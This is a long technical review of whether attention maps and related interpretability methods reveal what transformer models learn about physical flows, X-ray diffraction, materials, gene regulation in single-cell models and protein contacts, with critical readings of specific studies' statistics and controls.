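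One measurement in the appendix comes closer to that. For Navier-Stokes flow, Koren and colleagues compared the long axis of each slice with the local direction of flow, using the absolute cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for perfect alignment. The most elongated tenth of the slices averaged 0.80 and the roundest tenth 0.66. The paper gives no chance level, but two random directions in a plane average $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, so the roundest slices were barely better than chance and the most elongated were moderately aligned. Alignment rose steadily with elongation, as the paper's account predicts. The same figures for Transolver would help, because vortices stretch along the flow and any method that groups similar points might pick up some of that shape.

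The paper also shows a heat map of $P_{gk}$ as evidence that slices have preferred directions. This plot has a milder form of the ambiguity that affects queries and keys. Multiplying one feature and all its centres by 10 and dividing its column of $P$ by 100 leaves every distance unchanged. The logarithm changes by the same amount for every slice, so the change cancels in the softmax. Variation along a row can therefore come from arbitrary units, and only differences between the patterns of rows are meaningful.

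Some researchers instead build models whose parts are meant to be plotted. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *From Basis to Basis*, write that attention weights in equation solvers are "rarely tied to physically meaningful modes". Their model describes a flow using Gaussian bumps with explicit centres, widths and weights. These bumps, plotted as ellipses over the flow, are part of the model's calculation. But training includes a penalty that keeps the average centre near the point it describes, so the bumps' sensible placement is partly a result of the design.

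### Attention to missing peaks in X-ray diffraction

Baggett, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction*, are more careful with their attention maps. Their transformer predicts a crystal's symmetry from its powder X-ray diffraction pattern, a row of peaks at different angles. Certain symmetries make particular peaks vanish, so crystallographers look at the gaps as well as the peaks. The model sorts patterns into 99 extinction groups, each with its own set of missing peaks.

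In an early comparison, two transformers attended to small peaks as well as large ones, while a heat map for a convolutional network concentrated on the tallest. Baggett and colleagues call this "suggestive only" because the maps came from earlier models than their final ones. The convolutional network's map was also made with a different, gradient-based method, so some of the contrast may come from the methods.

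They then made attention maps for six measured mineral patterns, using a later version of the model. It had classified three correctly and assigned the other three to a related group with lower symmetry, its most common kind of mistake. In all six, much of the attention was spread widely outside the peaks. The misclassified patterns had somewhat more attention between the peaks than the correctly classified ones.

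That difference has no obvious interpretation. If the model detects missing peaks by attending to gaps, we might expect more of that attention in the correct cases. But noise that fills a gap could both attract attention and cause the mistake. Six patterns are too few to distinguish these explanations. Even if all three mistaken cases had scored higher than all three correct ones, chance alone would produce that order one time in 20. A much stronger comparison was possible, since the benchmark has 325 patterns, of which this version got about 31 right and made the lower-symmetry mistake on 191.

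Baggett and colleagues put the attention maps in the supplement and describe them as "qualitative diagnostics", not proof of how the model works. Their evidence about the mechanism comes from an extra position signal they gave the model, based on the physics of diffraction and calculated from $\sin^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is half the angle at which a peak appears. After training, this signal varied along almost a single line and changed steadily with $\sin^2\theta$.

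They also ran an ablation that removed the physics-based signal. One part of the model predicts separate symmetry features, which may or may not combine into exactly one possible extinction group. Without the signal, they never did so on the measured patterns. The size of this loss depends on the version of the model, since the share of valid combinations ranged from under 1% to 47% across the versions they trained. Still, the ablation could have shown that the signal was unnecessary, whereas almost any outcome of the six maps would have been compatible with the paper's conclusions.

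### A favourable case from materials science

Slautin, Pratiush and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships*, make the best case for reading attention directly. They accept that language researchers have found limits to this approach, but argue that it works well in materials science, where models can be simpler and inputs relate more directly to the property of interest.

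They began with a problem whose answer they knew. Each artificial spectrum had three well-separated peaks plus noise, and a transformer with one attention layer had to predict the height of the first peak, so only the region around that peak was useful. They scored each point of the spectrum by averaging the attention it received from all the others. They then compared these scores with those from SHAP, a widely used method that estimates an input's contribution by averaging the effect of adding it to different combinations of the other inputs.

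Attention and SHAP both highlighted the right region on 500 new spectra. Slautin and colleagues fitted a single bump to each set of scores. The bump's position correlated with the peak's true position at 0.97 for attention and 0.45 for SHAP. Its height followed the peak's height for SHAP but not for attention. Attention therefore showed which part of the spectrum the model weighted most, but not how much that part raised or lowered the prediction.

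This is a meaningful test because the attention weights could have been highest at the wrong peak. The result also fits the earlier findings for text, where attention was a better guide when each vector represented a single word. Here each vector entering the attention layer represents one point of the spectrum, and no earlier layer has mixed them. The result may not hold for deeper models. It also does not show that SHAP is generally worse, since the correlation depends on fitting a single bump to scores that may not have that shape.

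The second problem used measurements of a thin film of lead titanate, which is ferroelectric, meaning that a voltage can reverse its built-in electric polarisation. The film divides into domains whose polarisation either points up or down (c-domains) or lies in the plane of the film (a-domains). Models used a 9×9-pixel patch of a polarisation image to predict four properties that a microscope's tip had measured at the centre of the patch.

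For two of the properties, both attention and SHAP gave the most weight to the central pixels, where the tip had been. For the tip's resonance frequency, more pixels had high attention along walls between a- and c-domains, where the material's stiffness changes, but not along walls between two c-domains, where it hardly changes. For the voltage bias, attention followed the up and down c-domains. Slautin and colleagues attribute this to electric fields built into the film.

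Slautin and colleagues checked these readings against SHAP, other patch sizes and the known physics of the film. The agreement with SHAP is useful because SHAP is a separate method applied to the same network. Agreement with known physics is weaker evidence, since it mainly makes the maps plausible. Attention is calculated from the pixels, so a map assembled from many patches may trace domain walls regardless of what the model has learned. Training the same network on shuffled measurements would test this. They advise relying on statistical trends, not individual predictions.

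### Finding faults with attention maps

An attention map that can't explain a model may still help reveal a mistake. In the lead titanate patches, for example, the tip was at the centre, so the average map should peak there. A peak two pixels to the left would suggest that the image and the measurements were misaligned, which could raise the error slightly without anyone noticing.

Attention plots can also help find errors in equation solvers. Some meshes contain dummy points that pad every example to the same size, and any attention weight on these points means the mask has failed. In a simulation where the left edge joins the right, a seam in the attention suggests the position encoding treats the edges as far apart. Regular stripes may mean the program has flattened the grid in the wrong order.

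Maps can also help identify collapsed heads or slices. If several heads have identical maps for every input, or a slice receives almost no weight from any point, the model may be larger than it needs to be. Transolver's lookalike slices show that this evidence alone doesn't justify deleting them. Training a smaller model and comparing the errors takes longer but is reliable.

The inputs a model doesn't use are easier to spot than the ones it does, because an attention weight of zero passes nothing on, while a large weight may multiply a tiny value vector. If no head in the first layer gives any weight to the high-angle half of a diffraction pattern, those points can affect the output only through attention in later layers or through their own vectors. Blanking out that half and rerunning the model will show whether they affect it.

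## Single-cell gene models: attention read as gene regulation

Researchers in cell biology have read attention maps as evidence of which genes control which others, relying on them more heavily than the diffraction researchers, who kept theirs in a supplement. Biologists can test this reading by switching off one gene in living cells and measuring how the others respond.

### Gene expression and two models of it

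A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and usually then builds a protein from the copy. A gene's expression is the amount of its RNA in a cell. Nearly all cells in a body have the same genes, so a neuron and a liver cell differ mainly in which ones they express. Proteins called transcription factors attach to DNA and raise or lower the expression of particular target genes. Some target genes encode transcription factors themselves, so the links form a gene regulatory network. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* explains that researchers could use a map of this network to identify the key regulators in a disease and treatments that restore the network to normal.

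Single-cell RNA sequencing counts each gene's RNA molecules in individual cells. Two genes are co-expressed if their counts rise and fall together across cells, but this doesn't mean one controls the other. A third gene may control both, or both may be active in the same type of cell.

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on about 30 million and 33 million cells respectively. Each item in the input is a gene. Geneformer scales each gene's expression by that gene's typical level, then lists the cell's genes from highest to lowest. scGPT sorts expression levels into 50 bins and represents each gene by adding a vector for its identity to a vector for its expression bin. During training, Geneformer predicts hidden genes and scGPT predicts hidden expression levels. Neither model receives information about which genes regulate which.

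An attention map from one of these models has a row and a column for every gene, so it looks like a regulatory network. Geneformer's documentation describes pretraining as "encoding network hierarchy in the attention weights". The review *Advancing bioinformatics with large language models* and its 2026 version, *Advancing bioinformatics with language models*, present both models' attention matrices as an aid to inferring regulatory networks. *scPRINT*, which introduces another single-cell model, extracts a gene network from Geneformer by averaging all its attention heads.

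Geneformer is useful whether or not its attention reflects gene regulation. In *Current opinions on large cellular models*, Geneformer's lead author describes how the team used the model to discover a transcription factor that heart muscle cells need to generate force. They simulated changes to a cell's genes, then confirmed the finding by experiment.

### Which genes respond when one is switched off?

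In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested attention against experiments of this kind. The preprint appeared in February, and *BMC Genomics* published a revised version in July as *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*.

The main data came from K562, a leukaemia cell line in which other researchers had used CRISPRi to silence 2,024 genes, one per cell. The test had four steps.

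1. Run Geneformer on 2,000 unaltered K562 cells and record the attention weights in layer 13. (The model has 18 layers of 18 heads, and the layers are numbered from 0.)
2. Average the weights over the layer's heads and over the cells, to get one score for each ordered pair of genes.
3. For each silenced gene, rank the other genes by their scores.
4. Calculate the AUROC for telling genes whose expression changed from those whose expression did not.

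Kendiukhov had chosen layer 13 beforehand using brain data, so the choice did not favour attention on K562. The table gives the results for K562 and for RPE1, a retinal cell line. The attention scores for RPE1 come from layer 15. A gene's dropout is the share of cells in which sequencing detected no RNA from that gene.

| Score used to rank genes | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.748 |
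| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the gene's expression | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Mean expression | 0.84 | 0.851 |
| Dropout | 0.81 | 0.797 |
| All three gene statistics | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

In K562, attention did no better than a plain correlation calculated from the same cells. Both did much worse than variance. (The K562 figures for single gene statistics come from 151 silenced genes and those for attention from 280, but variance scored 0.887 in a later run with 269.)

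A gene's variance doesn't depend on which other gene the experimenters silence, so ranking genes by variance gives almost the same list for every experiment. That list predicted the responses better than scores specific to each pair of genes. Kendiukhov's explanation is that the test mostly measures susceptibility, because changes, whatever their cause, are easier to detect in genes with high expression and high variance.

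### Adding attention to simple statistics

Attention could still improve predictions beyond what the gene statistics provide. To test this, Kendiukhov paired each of 280 silenced genes with 1,999 possible responders, giving 559,720 pairs, of which 2.8% were real responses. A logistic regression predicted whether each possible responder responded, using that gene's mean, variance and dropout. On silenced genes it had not seen, its AUROC was 0.895. Adding attention changed the AUROC by −0.0004 (95% interval −0.001 to 0), and adding correlation changed it by −0.002.

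Results were similar with decision trees, other accuracy measures and unseen target genes. The largest gain was 0.009, a relative improvement of less than 4%, in a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

The published version adds a check that the procedure can detect links between genes. Kendiukhov simulated 300 genes, 20 of them transcription factors with known targets, and ran the same test. Pair scores now raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52, and by close to zero after the target labels were shuffled. This shows that the procedure can detect some links. But the simulation gave every gene the same variance, so variance could not help predict the responses. A simulation closer to the real data would include weak links among genes whose variance already predicts most of the responses.

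In RPE1 cells, attention scored 0.748 across 1,251 silenced genes and correlation scored 0.658, but adding attention to the gene statistics raised the score by only 0.0001. Kendiukhov concludes that attention was a better proxy for those statistics than correlation, and had not captured extra information about regulation.

Attention's lead over correlation also depends on which genes are ranked. The February supplement compares the two on the 418 silenced genes that were themselves among the 2,000 most variable. Correlation scored slightly higher when about 3,300 genes were ranked (0.723 against 0.699), but attention scored much higher when only the 2,000 most variable were ranked (0.762 against 0.593). In K562 experiments that raised a gene's expression instead of silencing it, correlation scored higher, at 0.65 against 0.55.

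### Controlling for expression level

If highly expressed genes receive more attention and also show changes more clearly, attention will predict responses even if it contains no information about regulation. Kendiukhov used two controls for this.

The first analysis matched each responding gene with up to five non-responding genes that had similar mean, variance and dropout. Attention's AUROC in K562 cells fell from 0.704 to 0.609, and adding attention to the gene statistics again made no difference.

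The two parts of that result are hard to reconcile. If the matching worked, the gene statistics should predict little, and a score with an AUROC of 0.609 should improve on them. The discrepancy may arise because 0.609 is an average over separate rankings, one for each silenced gene, while the regression uses a single weight for the attention scores from all of them. If some silenced genes have higher attention scores overall, the regression could miss information in the separate rankings. Rescaling the scores for each silenced gene would show whether this happened.

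The second control used TRRUST, a database of links between transcription factors and their targets compiled from published experiments. Kendiukhov predicted each attention score from the expression statistics of the genes, subtracted the prediction, and tested how well the remainder identified TRRUST links. The AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.54, a loss of about three quarters of the signal above chance. The same procedure lowered the AUROC of correlation scores only from 0.63 to 0.62.

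A third analysis in the February supplement controlled for how strongly the two genes in a pair were correlated, and attention kept 97% of its association with TRRUST links. This is compatible with the earlier result because the controls remove different things. Attention overlaps heavily with the properties of individual genes and only slightly with the correlation between them. According to the supplement, this makes the preprint's title, which claims that attention captures co-expression, imprecise. The published title no longer makes that claim.

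### Disabling heads before and after the measurement

Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well each identified TRRUST links, then disabled groups of them and repeated the K562 test. The table shows these results, along with those from disabling the nonlinear step that follows attention in a layer, as changes from a baseline AUROC of 0.704.

| Part disabled | Change in AUROC |
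|---|---|
| Top 10 "regulatory" heads | 0.0000 |
| Top 20 "regulatory" heads | −0.0003 |
| Top 50 "regulatory" heads | −0.0021 |
| 10 random heads | −0.0029 |
| 20 random heads | −0.0071 |
| 50 random heads | −0.0002 |
| All heads in layer 14 | 0.0000 |
| Nonlinear step in layer 15 | 0.0000 |
| Nonlinear steps in layers 13 to 15 | 0.0000 |
| Nonlinear step in layer 8 | −0.0053 |

Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones, and that the information that predicts responses is spread across the network. The test's design suggests a simpler explanation.

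The score is computed from a table of attention weights, apparently those of layer 13. Layer 13 is the primary layer in the methods, and the baseline of 0.704 is its score, whereas layer 15 scored 0.743. Layer 13's attention weights depend only on what earlier layers compute, so they can't change when anything in layer 14 or 15 is disabled, or when the nonlinear step that follows attention in layer 13 is disabled. All three of these interventions had exactly zero effect. Disabling the nonlinear step in layer 8, which comes before the measurement, did lower the score.

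If so, the three exact zeros are not evidence about regulation. The comparison between "regulatory" and random heads is also in doubt. TRRUST links are easiest to recover from late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads probably sit at or after the point of measurement. About 14 of 20 heads drawn at random from the whole model would be in layers 0 to 12, where they can affect the score.

Kendiukhov checked that the interventions altered the model's internal vectors and final output, and found that disabling "regulatory" heads changed the output 23 times as much as disabling random ones. But a late head can change the final output without affecting layer 13. A fairer test would score the model's own predictions, or draw the random heads from the same layers as the "regulatory" ones. It would also use many random sets of heads, since disabling 20 random heads lowered the score far more than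 disabling 50 did.

The published version adds an experiment on scGPT, which has 96 heads, and measures the recovery of TRRUST links rather than responses to silencing. Disabling the top 20 heads lowered the AUROC by 0.039 in immune tissue, 0.046 in kidney and 0.101 in brain. Disabling 20 random heads lowered it by an average of 0.063, 0.077 and 0.067 in the same tissues, with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.05. Choosing the top-ranked heads instead of random ones therefore made no consistent difference. A head's position may matter here too, because a head in the last layer has no later attention map to influence.

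*Interpreting Attention Mechanisms in Genomic Transformer Models*, a 2025 preprint on two DNA models and scGPT, compared heads within the same layer and found that those strongly associated with biological features mattered more for task performance than uninformative ones. This differs from Kendiukhov's result, but both can be right because the tasks differed. Comparing heads within a layer does, however, remove the effect of layer position.

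### Known links in the attention maps

Kendiukhov found better evidence that attention recovers known links than that it predicts responses. The next table gives the AUROC of Geneformer's attention in K562 cells for two kinds of known link. STRING is a database of interactions between proteins.

| Layer | Protein interactions (STRING) | Regulation (TRRUST) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.640 | 0.558 |
| 1 | 0.517 | 0.691 |
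| 4 | 0.546 | 0.686 |
| 8 | 0.530 | 0.631 |
| 13 | 0.574 | 0.708 |
| 15 | 0.525 | 0.750 |
| 17 | 0.485 | 0.664 |
| Correlation, for comparison | 0.562 | 0.649 |

Kendiukhov describes protein interactions as an early-layer signal and regulation as a late-layer one. Both trends are statistically significant, but they are less tidy than that description. The protein-interaction signal is concentrated in layer 0, but it is stronger in layer 13 than in layers 1, 4 and 8. The regulation score is already 0.691 in layer 1. Still, several layers recover regulatory links better than correlation does.

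In a separate check on nine transcription factors with at least four known targets each, layer 13 ranked the targets above other genes with an average AUROC of 0.654, and the AUROC was above chance for all nine.

Part of this success comes from how the database is built. Some transcription factors and targets have many recorded links, often because biologists have studied them heavily. A score that is high for these genes will recover many links. The February supplement tests for this by randomly rewiring TRRUST while keeping each gene's number of links the same. Attention scored 0.66 on the real database and 0.63 on average on the rewired ones. The difference was barely significant, and most of the signal above chance didn't depend on which gene was linked to which.

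The scores also vary widely with the tissue and the genes chosen. scGPT's attention scored between 0.46 and 0.51 against TRRUST in brain cells, and between 0.86 and 0.93 in kidney cells. A single AUROC for attention is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on new data.

### Grouping cells by state

Averaging attention over many cells can hide links that exist in only some of them. If 100 of 1,000 cells have a link with a strength of 0.6 and the others have none, the average is 0.06. To address this, Kendiukhov's Cell-State Stratified Interpretability groups cells with similar embeddings, scores each pair of genes within each group, and combines the scores, usually by taking the highest.

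Kendiukhov reports that this improved the recovery of TRRUST links in brain data by a factor of up to 1.85. The February supplement gives the same ratio for simulated data with six cell states, where the F1 score rose from 0.486 to 0.900. It reports much smaller gains for real Geneformer attention from 497 brain cells. The largest was in layer 8, where the AUROC rose from 0.529 to 0.590, while layer 13 stayed at 0.694. Even these figures use the best variant of the method for each layer. Choosing layer 13 instead of pooling all the layers helped far more, raising the AUROC from 0.543 to 0.694.

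In another test, on blood cells, the method recovered all 22 known immune links, compared with 19 without grouping. The idea is reasonable, and random groupings did not produce false gains. But the published algorithm calculates correlations within each group, so some of its successes are evidence about correlation, not attention.

### How a map can contain biology and add nothing

Suppose we write the attention score from silenced gene $i$ to possible responder $j$ as

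$$s_{ij} = a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the silenced gene's general level of attention, $b_j$ is how much attention gene $j$ receives across all genes, and $c_{ij}$ is specific to the pair. Only $c_{ij}$ can show that $i$ regulates $j$ in particular. When genes are ranked for one silenced gene, $a_i$ is the same for all of them and doesn't affect the order. If $b_j$ varies much more than $c_{ij}$, the ranking will be nearly the same whichever gene is silenced. Such a ranking may still predict responses well, because genes that receive a lot of attention may also be the ones that respond most readily to any silencing. But adding it to a regression that already includes each gene's variance will not improve the predictions.

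Zhang, Yang and Li (2026), in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, similarly split attention into a part that belongs to individual genes and a part specific to pairs. They studied scGPT and similar models that they trained themselves, and tested whether attention could separate 715 TRRUST links from pairs of genes with matching frequencies. The single-gene part had an AUROC of 0.80, while the pair-specific part was close to chance. The number of links each gene has in TRRUST separated the pairs almost perfectly, without any model. These results, from an independent group using a different approach, support Kendiukhov's main point.

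A map can also contain specific regulatory links that are too few for the K562 test to detect. Only 14 of the 280 silenced genes were transcription factors. On average, 56 of the 1,999 other genes responded to each silencing, many of them probably through a chain of intermediate genes. If each transcription factor had five direct targets among those 56, and attention identified all five perfectly, raising their score from the average AUROC of 0.895 to 1 would add about 0.009 to the average for those 14 experiments and only about 0.0005 to the average for all 280. Kendiukhov estimated that the test could reliably detect a change of 0.005, ten times as large.

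The 14 transcription factors showed the same pattern when Kendiukhov analysed them separately, but they are a small sample. The result is strong evidence against using attention to predict which genes will respond to silencing, but much weaker evidence about whether attention can identify a transcription factor's direct targets. The database results are more relevant to that question.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest why training might not teach a model much about regulation. They approximated their trained models' predictions of hidden genes with one fixed number per gene and three numbers per cell. The per-gene numbers alone reproduced 29% of what the models had learned beyond dataset averages, and adding the per-cell numbers raised this to 80%. The most important per-cell number was closely tied to how many genes the sequencing had detected, though in pretrained scGPT, cell type mattered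 more. A model can therefore achieve most of its predictive gain without learning which genes regulate which others. But when a cell had only about 18 visible genes, a model with attention recovered 17 percentage points more of the possible gain than a similar model without it.

### What sparse autoencoders found in the same models

Regulatory knowledge might be stored in the models' internal vectors even if it isn't visible in attention. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, March 2026) looked for it by splitting those vectors into features with sparse autoencoders. For Geneformer, each layer's autoencoder had 4,608 possible features and used 32 of them at a time. The study found 82,525 active features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT.

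To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether they overlapped with known gene groups in five databases. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's overlapped significantly with at least one group, such as genes involved in cell division, DNA repair or the immune response. Features for these well-known processes were most common in Geneformer's early layers.

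The regulatory test was much less successful. Kendiukhov compared the features' responses with the CRISPRi experiments for 48 transcription factors and found a response specific to the known targets for only three. Training the autoencoder on cells from several tissues raised this number to five, which suggests that the models limit the result, not the choice of cells.

The positive findings need a null comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that random directions in their models' internal space matched biological pathways at least as often as trained sparse-autoencoder features did. Fewer than 5% of the features reappeared when they retrained the autoencoder. A pathway label shows that a feature groups related genes, but random directions can do that too, so the share of labelled features doesn't measure what the model has learned.

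Kendiukhov also disabled 50 well-labelled Geneformer features. The typical feature changed the model's output at genes matching its label 2.36 times as much as at other genes. The test itself produces part of this difference, because each label came from the genes that activated the feature most, and removing a feature directly changes the vectors only where it is active. Repeating the test on random directions with matching labels would show how much of the effect comes from training.

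The study's claim that 99.8% of the features are invisible to standard linear analysis, a close relative of PCA, is weaker than it sounds. The study counted a feature as visible if its direction had a cosine above 0.7 with one of the top 50 axes in its layer. At most two perpendicular directions can be that close to the same axis, so if the features were all perpendicular, at most 100 of the 4,608 in a layer, or about 2%, could pass. The features are only roughly perpendicular, but the comparison was still bound to find few matches.

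The models' internals can still be useful for other purposes. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) extracted an algorithm for analysing blood-cell development from scGPT, and reports that the algorithm is competitive with existing methods.

### Testing against a complete network

Databases such as TRRUST contain only a fraction of real regulatory links, so a high score for an unlisted pair may be an error or a real link missing from the database. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by simulating cells with 128 genes and a fully known regulatory network. They trained a version of scGPT from scratch on these cells and combined it with a second model that predicts the effects of changing a gene.

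They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a saliency method, instead of attention. They objected that an attention map is the same whichever output one wants to explain, and cited the dispute over attention in text classifiers.

Relevance scores for the input genes identified direct links better on the real network than on 999 rewired versions that kept each gene's number of links, and the difference was modest but significant. The scores did not identify whether a link raised or lowered expression. This is a favourable setting for the method, but the model was only moderately good at its task, and its overall error was higher than if it had always predicted the average response.

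The researchers then simulated a more realistic case, in which a biologist knows the regulatory links only for the six genes that respond most to each change. The relevance scores did much better than randomly chosen targets, and better than scores shuffled between experiments, but they did no better on the true network than on the rewired ones. The scores identified the genes that respond strongly but did not separate direct targets from the rest. The researchers could easily have reported that the model had recovered the regulatory network if they had used only the first two comparisons.

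## Protein language models: attention heads that recover structural contacts

Protein models provide the best case for reading attention maps, whereas in the gene models attention added almost nothing to simple statistics of the data. In several protein models, a few attention heads link parts of a protein that touch when it folds, and researchers have checked these links against thousands of measured structures.

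### How evolution marks contacts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common types, each written as a letter. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. When the chain folds, it can bring together residues that are hundreds of positions apart in the sequence. Two residues usually count as a contact if a particular carbon atom in one is within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of the corresponding atom in the other. Long-range contacts, between residues at least 24 positions apart, are the most useful for working out the overall fold and the hardest to predict. A table of contacts has a row and a column for every residue, like an attention map.

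Contacts between residues leave correlations in the sequences of related proteins. Suppose a positively charged residue at position 12 touches a negatively charged one at position 60, and their attraction helps hold the fold together. A mutation that reverses one charge weakens the protein, but a second mutation that reverses the other charge restores the attraction. If half of the protein's relatives in other species have a positive charge at 12 and a negative one at 60, and the other half have the reverse, then each position is equally likely to be positive or negative, but the charge at one perfectly predicts the charge at the other.

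Most of the protein language models discussed here learn by filling in hidden residues in millions of sequences. In this example, a model that ignores position 60 gets the charge at position 12 right half the time, while one that attends to position 60 always gets it right. Training therefore rewards attention to contacts, even though the model never receives a structure.

Correlated positions in a protein are not always in contact. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may change together without touching. Shared ancestry can also make changes appear together for no physical reason, as *Phylogenetic Corrections and Higher-Order Sequence Statistics in Protein Families* (2025) points out. The older approach to contact prediction starts with an alignment, a table of related sequences with matching positions in the same column. It then fits a Potts model, which estimates the direct influence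 between all pairs of positions at once, so that the links from A to B and from B to C can account for the correlation between A and C.

### From a pattern in the maps to a contact predictor

In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) compared the attention maps of five protein transformers with structural contacts. They took all attention weights above 0.3 and calculated the share that linked residues in contact and at least six positions apart. For the best head in each model, this share was between 44.5% and 63.2%, although only 1.3% of all residue pairs are contacts. They also compared the heads with a null model that used shuffled attention weights.

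The 1.3% baseline is low because residues close together in the sequence touch more often than distant ones. A head that simply favoured residues six to ten positions away would probably beat it, though not by nearly as much. Vig and colleagues described their analysis as "purely associative" and did not claim that the heads explained the models' predictions.

Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, used this pattern to predict contacts. Their main model, ESM-1b, has 33 layers of 20 heads, so it produces 660 attention maps for each protein. They processed the maps in three steps.

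1. Make each map symmetric by combining it with its mirror image, since a contact has no direction.
2. Correct each map for background. If $m_{ij}$ is the score of a pair, $r_i$ the total of its row, $c_j$ the total of its column and $t$ the total of the whole map, the corrected score is $m_{ij} - r_i c_j / t$. This lowers the scores of residues that have high scores with everything.
3. Use a logistic regression to combine the 660 scores for each pair into a probability of contact. A penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful heads to zero.

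They fitted the regression on 20 proteins with known structures, and it kept 102 of the 660 heads. They then tested it on 14,842 other proteins. For a protein of length $L$, they took the $L/2$ highest-scoring long-range pairs and calculated the share that were real contacts. The table compares the results with those of Gremlin, a program that fits a Potts model to each protein's alignment.

| Method | Long-range precision |
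|---|---|
| Gremlin, using ESM-1b's training sequences | 43.1% |
| Gremlin, using larger alignments | 52.2% |
| Best single head | 38.1% |
| Plain average of ten heads | 49.4% |
| Regression fitted on one protein | 50.6% |
| Regression fitted on Gremlin's predictions | 51.3% |
| Regression fitted on 20 proteins | 53.3% |

The regression could not have learned much about folding from 20 structures or from one, though results with one structure varied considerably with the choice of protein. The version fitted on Gremlin's predictions used no structures. The information about contacts must therefore have come mainly from training the language model on sequences. Contact precision also rose steadily during that training, as the model got better at predicting hidden residues, so the architecture alone can't explain the precision.

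Some of the apparent errors were informative too. For one protein, the model predicted contacts that were missing from the structure of the single chain. The protein works as a pair of identical chains, and the predicted contacts were between the two chains.

### How simplified attention is related to Potts models

Bhattacharya, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Potts and Transformer Protein Models Through the Lens of Simplified Attention*, showed why attention is a natural place to find contacts. Leaving aside terms for single positions, a Potts model gives a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_L$ the probability

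$$P(x_1, \dots, x_L) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\sum_{i<j} W^{ij}(x_i, x_j)\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Each $W^{ij}$ is a table of 20×20 numbers that gives the preference for every combination of amino acids at positions $i$ and $j$. A pair's contact score is the square root of the sum of the squares in its table, followed by the background correction described above.

This model learns every table separately, even though the same kinds of interaction, such as attraction between opposite charges, occur all over a protein. Factored attention, which physicists later adapted for quantum magnets, shares them:

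$$W^{ij}(x_i, x_j) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^h_{ij}\, V^h(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $V^h$ is one 20×20 table for head $h$, and $\alpha^h$ is that head's symmetrized attention map. The map gives the positions that interact, and the table describes how they interact. The queries and keys depend only on position, so each head has the same map for every sequence in the alignment. With enough heads, each head could represent a single pair of positions, and the model would be an ordinary Potts model.

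Sharing reduces the number of parameters. For a protein of 200 residues, a Potts model needs about 8 million, while factored attention with 256 heads of size 32 needs 3.4 million. For a protein of 400 residues, the Potts model needs about 32 million and factored attention needs 6.7 million.

Factored attention was almost as accurate as Potts models across 748 protein families, with a median precision for the top $L$ contacts of 0.46 compared with 0.47. Bhattacharya and colleagues also took the tables $V^h$ learned from one family and reused them unchanged in the other 747, training only the queries and keys. Precision fell by more than 0.05 in only six families. The kinds of interaction are therefore largely the same across proteins, and the attention maps can encode most of what is specific to each family.

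This algebra applies to one layer trained on one family. A full transformer has many layers and calculates a new map for each sequence, so the algebra explains why its maps might contain contacts but doesn't guarantee that they do. For comparison, Bhattacharya and colleagues averaged the six of ProtBERT-BFD's 480 heads that had predicted contacts best on 500 families. The median precision was 0.48. Choosing the best six doesn't measure how much contact signal the other 474 contain, although later work cites this result as evidence that six heads carry most of it.

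### The Categorical Jacobian

Another way to extract contacts ignores attention and changes the input instead. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, introduced this method, the Categorical Jacobian. They replaced each residue with every possible amino acid in turn, ran the model, and recorded how its predictions changed at all the other positions:

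$$J_{i,a,j,b} = f_{j,b}(x \text{ with } x_i \to a) - f_{j,b}(x)$$

Here $f_{j,b}$ is the model's score for amino acid $b$ at position $j$, before the softmax. The method produces a 20×20 table of changes for every pair of positions and converts it into a contact score, as for a Potts model.

The two kinds of table are directly comparable. In a Potts model, the score for amino acid $b$ at position $j$ is a sum of one term from each other position. Replacing the residue at position $i$ with $a$ changes only one of these terms, so

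$$J_{i,a,j,b} = W^{ij}(a,b) - W^{ij}(x_i,b)$$

Subtracting averages from the table removes the second term and leaves the couplings, which are also centred on zero. For a Potts model, the method therefore returns exactly the couplings the model learned.

The Jacobian of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, the successor to ESM-1b, had a long-range precision of 0.80 on 1,431 proteins. A linear model fitted to each protein's alignment scored 0.67. A predictor that combines ESM-2's attention maps scored higher than both, at 0.87, but it was trained on labelled structures.

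The Jacobian's tables also resembled the linear model's couplings, more closely in larger models, which suggests that ESM-2 has stored statistics about residues that evolve together. To find out how it retrieves them, Zhang and colleagues hid an entire protein except for two short segments that touch, then gradually revealed more residues. Revealing the segments' neighbours restored the predicted contacts about three times as efficiently as revealing random residues. The contacts often reappeared abruptly. In a starch-binding protein, the model did not predict the contact between two helices with 13 neighbours revealed beside each segment, but fully recovered it with 14. The researchers concluded that the model recognises pairs of sequence motifs that usually touch, rather than working out the fold from physics.

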